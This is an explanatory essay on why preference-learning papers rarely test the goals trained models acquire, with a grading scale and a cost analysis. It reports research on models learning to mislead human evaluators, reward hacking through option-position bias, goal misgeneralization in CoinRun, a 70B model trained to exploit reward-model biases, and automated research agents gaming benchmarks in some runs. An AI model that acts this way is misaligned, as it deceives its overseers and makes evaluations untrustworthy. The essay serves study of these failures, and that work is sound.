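# Why reward-modeling and preference-learning papers seldom test the goals their trained models acquire

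## Preference learning and the goal a trained model acquires

Preference learning is a family of methods for training an AI model from comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same request, and training then shifts the model towards answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that RLHF became the main way to fine-tune large language models before release, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in a formula.

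A paper that proposes a new preference-learning method usually reports how often judges prefer the new model's answers to those of an older model. It seldom reports a test of which goal the model acquired in training. Several goals can fit the same training comparisons but lead to different behaviour in situations the comparisons did not cover. Four possible explanations for the rarity of such tests are their cost, the lack of a known true answer to check the results against, the norms of peer review, and the division of the necessary expertise between separate groups of researchers.

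### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

Preference learning starts with a language model that can already continue text and that developers have usually fine-tuned on good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. The model receives a prompt and produces two answers, and a human rater picks one. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the answers are Canberra and Sydney. A rater who knows the capital picks Canberra, and the dataset gains a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The record doesn't include why the rater chose Canberra or how much better that answer was.

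To get from such records to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the scores fix the probability of the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the chance. This is one of several ways in which comparisons leave the underlying reward undetermined.

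A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. For each pair in the dataset, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores Canberra two points above Sydney and the rater chose Canberra, the penalty is 0.13. If the rater chose Sydney, it is 2.13. With enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. But the data are noisy. Casper and colleagues cite three studies in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time.

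In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the model that produces answers and learns to score well. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the average, over prompts x and its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. (The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty".) The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues report that without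 it, language models often drift into nonsense.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

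The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels, leaving a loss written in terms of the policy's probabilities. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the starting model, lowers the rejected answer's, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training, and notes that the loss still includes the drift penalty through the starting model. Researchers still use these equations. For example, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, use them to build a method for combining several human values in one model.

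### Objective, scores and acquired goal

Papers in this field often conflate three things that a test of goals has to distinguish. The *objective* is what the developers write down, here the formula with its reward and its penalty. The *scores* are the numbers a particular reward model gives to answers. The *acquired goal* is the aim that best explains what the trained policy does across situations, including ones absent from training. Anyone with access to the code and the reward model can read off the objective and the scores, but researchers have to infer the acquired goal from the policy.

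Xu and colleagues, for example, define a policy's "alignment performance" on a value as its expected reward, and estimate it from reward-model scores on a small validation set. This definition is convenient for choosing between candidate models, which is how they use it. But a reader who takes "alignment" to mean that the policy pursues the value is inferring an acquired goal from scores, without an experiment to support the inference. DPO doesn't provide that experiment either, since it has no separate reward model and its implicit score is just another way of writing the policy's own probabilities.

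The distinction matters because different faults need different repairs. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, because raters reward what they approve of, which can differ from what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with an imperfect reward on question answering and programming tasks learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then improved the reward by giving it only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' mistaken approvals rose much less than before.

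A second kind of fault can occur even when the reward is perfect. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a faulty reward "goal misspecification" and distinguish it from "goal misgeneralization", where a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety testing but different behaviour in use. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the same distinction by separating the objective designers intend, the one they build into the system, and the one that best describes the system's resulting behaviour.

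By Shah and colleagues' definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well there. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it, so saying that a model has acquired a goal in this sense does not imply that it has experiences or plans explicitly. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. Bengio and colleagues go further and write of an AI's "internal representation of its goal", which behaviour alone would not establish.

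The modest definition still excludes many failures. Shah and colleagues say a model has misgeneralized its goal only if it visibly keeps its skills and performs some other task nearly as well as possible. One agent they studied did not meet this requirement. It got stuck when they flipped its view of the world upside down, but nothing in its behaviour pointed to a different goal.

### The CoinRun experiment

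The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not played. The character starts on the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a coin on the far right, which gives the only reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million time steps. The researchers wanted the agent to collect coins, so it earned 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at a random reachable spot, the agent still avoided the enemies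 and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to run to the end of the level or to head for the wall there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, which fits a goal of moving right but not one of reaching the wall. They also examined the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates peaked just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic's estimates were therefore a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, even though the same reward had shaped both.

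Counting coins alone would have hidden much of this, because a character that runs the length of a level bumps into many coins on the way. When a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment, the agent picked up the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper plausibly attributes the small difference to better avoidance of hazards.

No score on the training levels could have revealed the problem. The coin is always at the end of the level, so a run reaches both or neither. An agent whose goal is the coin therefore earns the same score on every level, 10 points or 0, as an agent whose goal is the end. Testing on another 100,000 levels from the same generator would only measure that score more precisely, since their coins also lie at the end. To separate the two goals, someone has to build a level where the coin is somewhere else.

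When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often at test time. But it is hard to know in advance which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed during training, and that nobody thinks about most of them until they change.

The two goals need not match perfectly in training, either. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

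### Language models, truth and the rater's belief

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, always put the correct answer at option A, and rewarded correct choices. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same amount. They then tested the models on 135 unseen questions with the options shuffled. The biased training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.31 and raised its share of A answers from 0.26 to 0.94. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and selected A anyway. But larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. An ambiguous reward makes the wrong goal possible,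 but researchers have to measure whether a given model acquires it.

Preference data contain a less artificial ambiguity. A rater comparing factual answers prefers the one they believe, so "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" favor the same answer whenever the rater is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a version of this problem for a model that answers questions about what a security camera shows. An honest model, or "direct translator", reports what it has worked out about the scene, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

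Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer, and that the rater picks the true answer in 950 of them. On those 950 the two goals agree, and the labels fit both. Only the other 50 pairs can separate them. Perhaps the rater thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On such a pair the label favours the false answer, so "say what the rater believes" matches all 1,000 labels and "say what is true" matches 950. The few pairs that distinguish the goals thus push training towards the unwanted one, as Christiano and colleagues observed of any human mistake. (This applies to mistakes that follow a pattern. A policy cannot learn to predict random slips.)

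Fresh comparisons from the same rater would not expose the problem. If the rater kept making errors at the same rate, a policy that copies the rater's beliefs would agree with 100% of the new labels and a truthful policy with 95%, so the truthful one would look slightly worse. Since real raters agree as little as 63% of the time, a five-point gap would also be easy to attribute to noise. Finding out which goal the policy acquired requires finding pairs like those 50, and because the labels do not mark them, this takes another source of truth, such as an atlas in the case of Australia. Many of the questions people ask language models have no reference that is so easy to consult.

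Better raters solve only part of this problem. If the rater is right on all 1,000 pairs, the labels no longer favour the wrong goal, but no pair in the data separates the two goals. Christiano and colleagues note that both kinds of model then behave identically in training, and that it is not obvious which one training would produce. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training produces an honest model, and it does not cover methods that examine the model's internals.

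Cases from real preference training are harder to interpret than CoinRun. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained mostly innocent questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. Or the raters, whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness first, may have preferred such answers, in which case the policy learned what the labels rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels on harmful questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. They had designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so those examples give little information about how often it happens in practice. They asked for systematic measurements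 of how often a model pursues a different goal when a feature that was fixed during training changes.

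## How to tell whether a paper tested the acquired goal

A test of the acquired goal must give different results depending on which goal the policy acquired. A reader can check any result in an evaluation section by imagining a second policy that learned a different goal that fits the training data equally well, and working out how it would have scored. If both policies would have scored the same, the result is no evidence about which goal the paper's policy acquired.

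To do this, the reader first writes down the goal that the paper claims for its method, such as helpfulness or honesty. The reader then notes who or what labelled the training pairs, and thinks of at least one other goal that would have earned the same labels. After that it is a matter of listing every measurement of the trained policy, including those in the appendices, and giving the paper the highest grade on this scale that its evidence reaches:

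1. Preference scores only: people, an LLM judge or a reward model prefer the new policy's answers.
2. Skill checks: the policy still does well on tests of knowledge, reasoning or mathematics.
3. Unfamiliar inputs: the policy behaves as intended in situations of a different kind from those in training.
4. Separating cases: the researchers name a rival goal and test situations in which it calls for different behaviour.
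5. Model internals: the researchers find what represents a goal inside the model, and show that altering it redirects the behaviour.

A low grade matters when a paper, or someone citing it, claims that the method makes models honest, safe or aligned with human values. A paper that claims only to have made DPO more stable does not need to test the model's goals.

### Preference scores and skill checks

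Recent papers on preference learning often use three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In MT-Bench, the judge usually rates conversations from 1 to 10.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) changes DPO's loss so that it compares two answers piece by piece instead of as wholes. The chat model, trained from Llama 3 8B, had a length-corrected win rate of 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.3% for DPO, and gained slightly on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. These results make it unlikely that the new loss produces answers the judge rates lower. But they cannot distinguish a policy that aims to help the user from one that aims to write what such judges rate highly, because both would win.

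The same paper reports accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of mathematics problems, but those scores are for other models, which the researchers had trained on mathematics. The main text has no skill scores for the chat model, so it earns the lowest grade. Readers should check that all the evidence they combine is about the same policy.

Skill tests can reveal damage that doesn't show up in win rates. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) propose RoPO, a version of DPO that restricts how training may change the model's weights. They trained a model on eight sets of commonsense questions, then gave it chat and preference training and tested how much it had retained. With SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 3.4% to 12.7%, but its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ fell from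 74.2% to 33.6%. With RoPO, its AlpacaEval 2 score was 13.7% and its BoolQ accuracy was 74.7%.

Such checks can rule out that a higher win rate came with a broad loss of ability. They also help interpret a later goal test, since a policy that has lost its skills may behave badly without having acquired a different goal. But they can't identify the goal, because a policy that aims at the truth and one that aims at the rater's approval both do best by answering 56 when asked for 7 times 8.

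Three other recent papers reach the same grade. One, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), changes a single term in DPO's loss to make a method called HyPO. The paper reports an average relative gain of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and adds six skill tests. Another, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025), plots win rate against average accuracy on ten language tasks over five rounds of training, so readers can see how much accuracy each method loses as its win rate changes.

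*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports its skill checks in an appendix, so a reader who stopped at the main text would have graded the paper too low. Its method, MetaAPO, mixes stored comparisons with fresh ones from the policy being trained. MetaAPO raised the average on six skill tests from 63.08 to 65.79, although the score for following precise instructions fell from 70.98 to 68.21.

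TruthfulQA, one of those six tests and one that HyPO's developers also used, consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. These questions can separate the goals "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" when the rater shares the misconception. MetaAPO raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.85 to 55.47, but its rater was GPT-4, which had labelled the training pairs. On questions that GPT-4 answers correctly, both goals lead to the true answer. To separate them, the researchers would have needed questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. Whether a question separates two goals depends on the training labels, so no benchmark can serve as a goal test for every paper.

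### Unfamiliar inputs and the automated researchers

A policy may behave well only on inputs that resemble its training data, or only on the benchmark its developers were trying to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took unusual care to rule out both possibilities. They had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, develop training methods to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

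Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each, the evaluation computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.64 and 0.25 would give 0.40, but a zero on either would give zero overall, so an agent couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling on the other. The paper also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score on one of three skill tests.

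Several further tests used situations the agents had not been optimising for. The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used these hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to examine further, so those scores are a less independent check on the chosen methods. The final test used Petri, an open-ended audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen methods beat the baseline for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. They also still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

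The study contains evidence that these extra tests were necessary. When agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Monitoring of 1,601 runs also revealed cheating in 2.4% of them, including attempts to build training data that imitated the benchmark. The researchers excluded those runs.

For most of the failures, Chen and colleagues can therefore rule out that the improvement was confined to the benchmarks the agents were working on. They say their safeguards make a gain hard to achieve without "a genuine behavioral change", and the evidence supports this. But more than one goal can produce a genuine change in behaviour. Suppose a method against sycophancy trains only on conversations in which the user is wrong. The model could learn to hold to the truth or to contradict users. With either goal, it would do well in any new conversation with a mistaken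 user, even on an unfamiliar topic. A conversation with a user who is right and insists on it would distinguish the two goals, and an audit that explores freely might produce one. Even then, a score that counts only how often the model gives in would not detect a needless contradiction.

### Separating cases and minimax-regret training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, start from two possible goals for a simulated mouse in a maze, where cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The true goal is to go to the cheese, and the rival, or "proxy", goal is to go to the corner.

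They define in advance which mazes can be used to tell the goals apart. A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so training in it gives no signal against the proxy. A maze is *distinguishing* by an amount C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the highest achievable return on the true goal, where return is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. The maze is non-distinguishing when the cheese is in the corner and usually distinguishing when the cheese is far from it.

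This makes it possible to prove that the wrong goal can survive ordinary training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that heads for the corner in those mazes, and does as well as possible in the rest, loses at most 0.01 of average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. Now suppose every maze the mouse meets after training is distinguishing by 0.5. The theorem then guarantees that some policy acceptable in training pursues the corner perfectly in these mazes and falls more than 0.5 short of the best possible return for the cheese. The theorem does not show how often training finds such a policy.

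Minimax-regret training changes which mazes the mouse sees. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a maze θ and the return of the current policy π:

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of return(π′, θ) − return(π, θ)

An adversary searches for mazes where the policy's regret is large, and the policy trains on them to minimize its worst regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the policy's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest possible also gets a return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of mazes, including one made up entirely of distinguishing mazes.

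In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly generated mazes produced mice that pursued the wrong goal. Existing methods based on regret were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that the theory describes, and some still misgeneralised. More advanced versions misgeneralised less often. The study deserves its grade because the researchers named a rival goal and measured behaviour where the two goals diverge, so they would have seen if the method had failed completely.

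The training method doesn't transfer easily to preference learning because it assumes a reliable reward in the distinguishing mazes. Its designers acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such rare cases, and preference data often violate the assumption. If the rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an adversary that computes regret from the rater's labels will count the answer "Canberra" as a failure and train the model against it. The form of the test transfers better, because an evaluator can check answers against a source of truth that the training never used.

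A separating case can rule out only the rival goals it was built to test. In CoinRun, moving the coin ruled out the coin as the agent's goal but could not show whether the goal was to move right or to reach the wall. A reader should report such a result as "the policy follows A rather than B in these cases" and leave open whether a third goal would explain the behaviour better.

### Evidence from model internals

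The highest grade is for evidence about how a goal produces behaviour. Finding a signal in the model that varies with a goal is not enough, because such a signal can be a poor guide to behaviour, as the critic was in CoinRun. A stronger experiment would alter the part of the model that seems to represent the goal and check whether the agent changes course as predicted. If it does, that counts against explanations in which the part merely accompanies the behaviour, though other parts might still take over in situations nobody tried.

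Papers can examine a model's internals for reasons unrelated to goals. For example, in the RoPO study, Yang and colleagues measured how closely the directions of neurons were bunched together. DPO increased the bunching and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it. They took this as a sign that DPO makes the model's representations redundant. This redundancy may help explain forgetting and long-winded answers, but the neurons could be bunched or evenly spread whatever goal the policy had.

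### Seven papers graded

The table applies the scale to the five papers on preference learning and to the two studies that went further.

| Paper | Evidence about the trained policy | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oi and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | 1, on the main text | The mathematics scores belong to other models |
| Najafi and Fyshe | AlpacaEval 2, ten language tasks | 2 | The added tasks measure knowledge and reasoning |
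| Yang and colleagues (RoPO) | Three win-rate benchmarks, human ratings, answer length, retained knowledge | 2 | The tests on other kinds of question measure forgetting |
| Yuan and colleagues (HyPO) | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, held-out pairs, six skill tests | 2 | The held-out pairs cannot separate goals that fit the same labels |
| Yang and colleagues (MetaAPO) | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, a second reward model, six skill tests | 2 | TruthfulQA does not target the mistakes of the training rater |
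| Chen and colleagues | Safety benchmarks, skill tests, hidden benchmarks, open-ended audits | 3 | The comparison is between failure rates before and after training, with no rival goal |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Mazes in which the cheese and the corner call for different routes | 4 | The researchers name both goals and define the cases that separate them |

The contrast is somewhat unfair to the preference-learning papers, because moving cheese in a maze is much easier than finding prompts on which two possible goals would make a chat model respond differently.

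### Measurements that resemble a goal test

Safety benchmarks are probably the easiest to misread, since they test the behavior people worry about when they ask about a model's goals. Suppose a benchmark consists of harmful requests and a model refuses 98% of them. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, or to refuse any request that mentions poison, weapons or drugs. To separate these goals, the benchmark would need innocent questions that use the same words, such as how to keep a dog away from rat poison. Some safety benchmarks contain such questions. A reader has to look at the benchmark's items and the training data before deciding whether the score distinguishes between possible goals.

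A held-out preference set consists of labelled pairs that the developers kept out of training. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. This is a sensible way to test whether the method learned the preferences or only the training pairs. But new pairs from the same kind of rater repeat the ambiguities and systematic mistakes of the training data, so agreement with them cannot identify which goal the model acquired.

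Reward accuracy, a similar figure, is the share of pairs in which a model's internal score is higher for the preferred answer. Najafi and Fyshe used it on held-out pairs to choose their training settings, and found that it was highest at the smallest value of β, the strength of the drift penalty, for every model. It measures how well the scores reproduce the labels, but it involves no new answers from the policy, so it cannot show what the policy does when it writes its own.

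Some researchers use a second reward model to score the policy's answers. Yang and colleagues did this for MetaAPO with an openly available model whose training data did not overlap with theirs, and MetaAPO's answers again scored higher than DPO's. Such a check can reveal that a policy has merely exploited a quirk of one reward model. But if the raters whose judgments were used to train the two reward models share a bias, the policy can score well on both by exploiting that bias.

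The phrase "out of distribution" can also mislead. The RoPO paper uses it for commonsense questions put to a model whose preference training was on mathematics. The model scored 58.7% and 81.3% on two sets of these questions, about the same as before that training. The experiment measured whether the model had kept its knowledge, and the paper presents it that way, but the grade for unfamiliar inputs requires evidence that the *intended behaviour* carried over.

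### How rare the tests are

All five preference-learning papers in the table stop at preference scores or skill checks. This is weak evidence about the field, because the five are not a random sample. They are recent papers that report the usual win-rate benchmarks, so the table illustrates the scale but can't show how common each grade is. Even a random sample of five would be too small to settle much. If 45% of all such papers contained a goal test, a sample of that size would still include none about one time in twenty.

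Several papers describe their evaluations as following earlier work. Yang and colleagues write that, like most existing work, they tested RoPO's alignment on instruction-following tasks. Yuan and colleagues closely followed the experimental settings of earlier papers, and Oi and colleagues took theirs from the paper that introduced SimPO. When research groups copy an evaluation, whatever it leaves out is likely to be missing from many papers. *Style over Substance* (2024), a critique of LLM judges, remarked that many papers relied mainly or only on benchmarks of this kind.

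No one appears to have published a systematic count since, so "seldom" is a reasonable judgement about papers that propose preference-learning methods rather than a measured rate. It does not apply to research on goal misgeneralisation, where such tests are the main subject.

A count would not be hard to design. Researchers could list every paper from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2024 to 2026 that proposes a preference-learning or reward-modeling method and trains a policy with it, then draw perhaps 300 at random. Two coders would independently grade each paper, including its appendices, and record the passage that justifies the grade. For any paper graded 4 or 5, they would also have to list the rival goals and the behaviour each predicts. A third person would settle disagreements.

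The coders' agreement needs a statistic that allows for chance. Cohen's kappa is the usual choice:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on almost every paper if one category is rare, as goal tests probably are. Suppose each coder finds seven goal tests among the 300 papers, and they agree on four of them. They disagree on only six papers, so they agree on 98%, but kappa is just 0.56 because two coders who each found so few goal tests would agree on about 95% of papers by chance. The researchers should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements alongside kappa.

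If six of 300 papers tested the acquired goal, the estimated share would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Most people would call that "seldom", but they wouldn't say the same of 20%, which would also give anyone planning such a test about sixty examples to learn from.

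## What the test costs in training runs, compute and engineering

The most obvious explanation for the rarity of acquired-goal tests is that they cost too much. The bill has four parts:

total cost = (conditions × seeds × cost per training run) + (models tested × answers per model × cost of generating and judging an answer) + tools for reading internals + (staff hours × hourly cost)

A condition is one version of the training, such as DPO on a particular dataset. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and repeating the run with other seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. The first term includes only extra runs. Developing a new method already requires training a policy, so testing that policy on new prompts adds nothing to this term. Researchers need extra runs if they want to make the training data ambiguous on purpose, or to train a control model on data without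 the ambiguity.

Prices vary between providers, and many universities own their GPUs, so the dollar figures here use assumed prices: $3 per hour for a data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100, $5 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that an LLM judge reads, and $50 per hour for a doctoral researcher's time, including overheads. Readers can substitute local prices.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per model parameter for every token. DPO takes about eight because it also runs a frozen copy of the starting model. Training an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about 1.28 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, would finish in 53 minutes. Loading, padding and saving make real runs several times slower, so four GPU-hours, or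 $12, is a safer guess.

### What a win rate costs

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and comes with stored answers from its baseline model. If the LLM judge reads 1,200 tokens per comparison, a full run uses about a million tokens and costs about $5. An 8B model generates its 805 answers in well under half an hour of GPU time. With an hour of staff time to start the scripts and check the output, the total is less than $60, nearly all of it for labor.

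The evaluation takes so few resources because other people have already built most of it. They wrote the prompts, collected the baseline answers and tuned the judge's instructions, and researchers can reuse all of this in every later paper. Separating cases are harder to share because they depend on each paper's training data.

### Cheapest design: move the right answer

Mishra and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Creating test cases that distinguish choosing the correct answer from choosing A took little work, because they only had to shuffle the options. The comparisons required much more training. They trained ten models of 0.5B to 14B parameters, each on the biased questions and on a shuffled version of the same questions, with three seeds, which makes 60 training runs if every combination ran. They then trained the biased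 models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions to see whether the habit would go away, adding as many as 30 shorter runs.

They kept the runs cheap by using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They don't report their GPU-hours, but if an 8B run took ten hours on one GPU and the time rose in proportion to model size, the 60 runs would take about 320 GPU-hours and cost just under $1,000. A group studying one 8B model would need only six runs, for $180. Testing added little to the cost, since each model answered fewer than 300 questions.

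The control runs make the result interpretable. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 26% on the shuffled test and chose A 99% of the time. After the same training on shuffled questions, it scored about 67% and chose A 33% of the time. Without this control, a reader might suspect that such a small model was bad at the questions.

Using only a few training seeds can leave the results very imprecise. After biased training, Llama 3.1-8B gave the right number in its reasoning but still selected a wrong option in about 16% of answers, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across seeds. With three seeds, a rough 95% confidence interval extends 28 points on either side of that average. Ten seeds with the same spread would reduce this to 8 points. More test questions would barely help, because most of the variation arises in training.

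Some of the most informative checks need very little compute or engineering. The researchers gave the models one question about choosing a career, with "killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the killing option in 84% of 50 samples. To test whether this reflected a corrupted sense of right and wrong or a preference for option A, they swapped the two options and sampled 50 more short answers. The rate fell to 0%, which showed that the model was following the position. After the extra training on shuffled questions, the model still chose the harmful option 70% of the time when it was at A.

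Judging the answers caused more trouble than generating them. Mishra and colleagues used an LLM judge and a simple program that looked for the correct number to find answers where the reasoning was right but the choice was wrong. For the biased Qwen2.5-3B, the program found this mismatch in 19% of answers and the judge in 66%. Some gap is expected because the program is stricter, but someone has to read a sample of answers to learn which figure is closer to the true rate, and that work should be counted as staff time.

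The design takes few resources because the ambiguity is artificial and the researchers knew what it was. They chose a very strong ambiguity and acknowledge that weaker ones may behave differently. Finding the ambiguities in an ordinary preference dataset could therefore take more resources.

### A planted goal in a 70B model

A test comes closer to real preference training when the model could have learned to please its reward model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, set up such a case with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then used DPO to favor answers that exploited the biases, but removed training examples that involved five of them.

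Training never rewarded those five biases, so they can distinguish a policy that aims to do whatever reward models favour from one that has only learned the rewarded habits. The first would exploit them because the documents had described them, while the second would have no reason to. The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of these biases and for each of five biases from training, so each version of the model gave 1,000 answers.

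DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the high-scoring answers without showing it the low-scoring ones, increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced it for the held-out ones. Sheshadri's team suggest that their filter may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, and supervised fine-tuning would copy its absence. DPO learns from the contrast between a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, so if neither exploits the held-out bias, the contrast doesn't discourage it. The team had to train with both methods to see that the choice made a difference.

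The results on held-out biases rule out a policy that learned only the trained habits, but the evidence for the wider goal is weaker. When the researchers described an entirely new bias in the prompt, the model exploited it only slightly more if they attributed the bias to a reward model than if they attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the earlier model that this study replicates, the corresponding difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

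A 70B model costs more to train than an 8B model. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold, and each training token needs almost nine times as much arithmetic. Even so, training on 10,000 pairs would take about four GPU-hours by the rule of thumb and perhaps 16 in practice, which would cost about $50.

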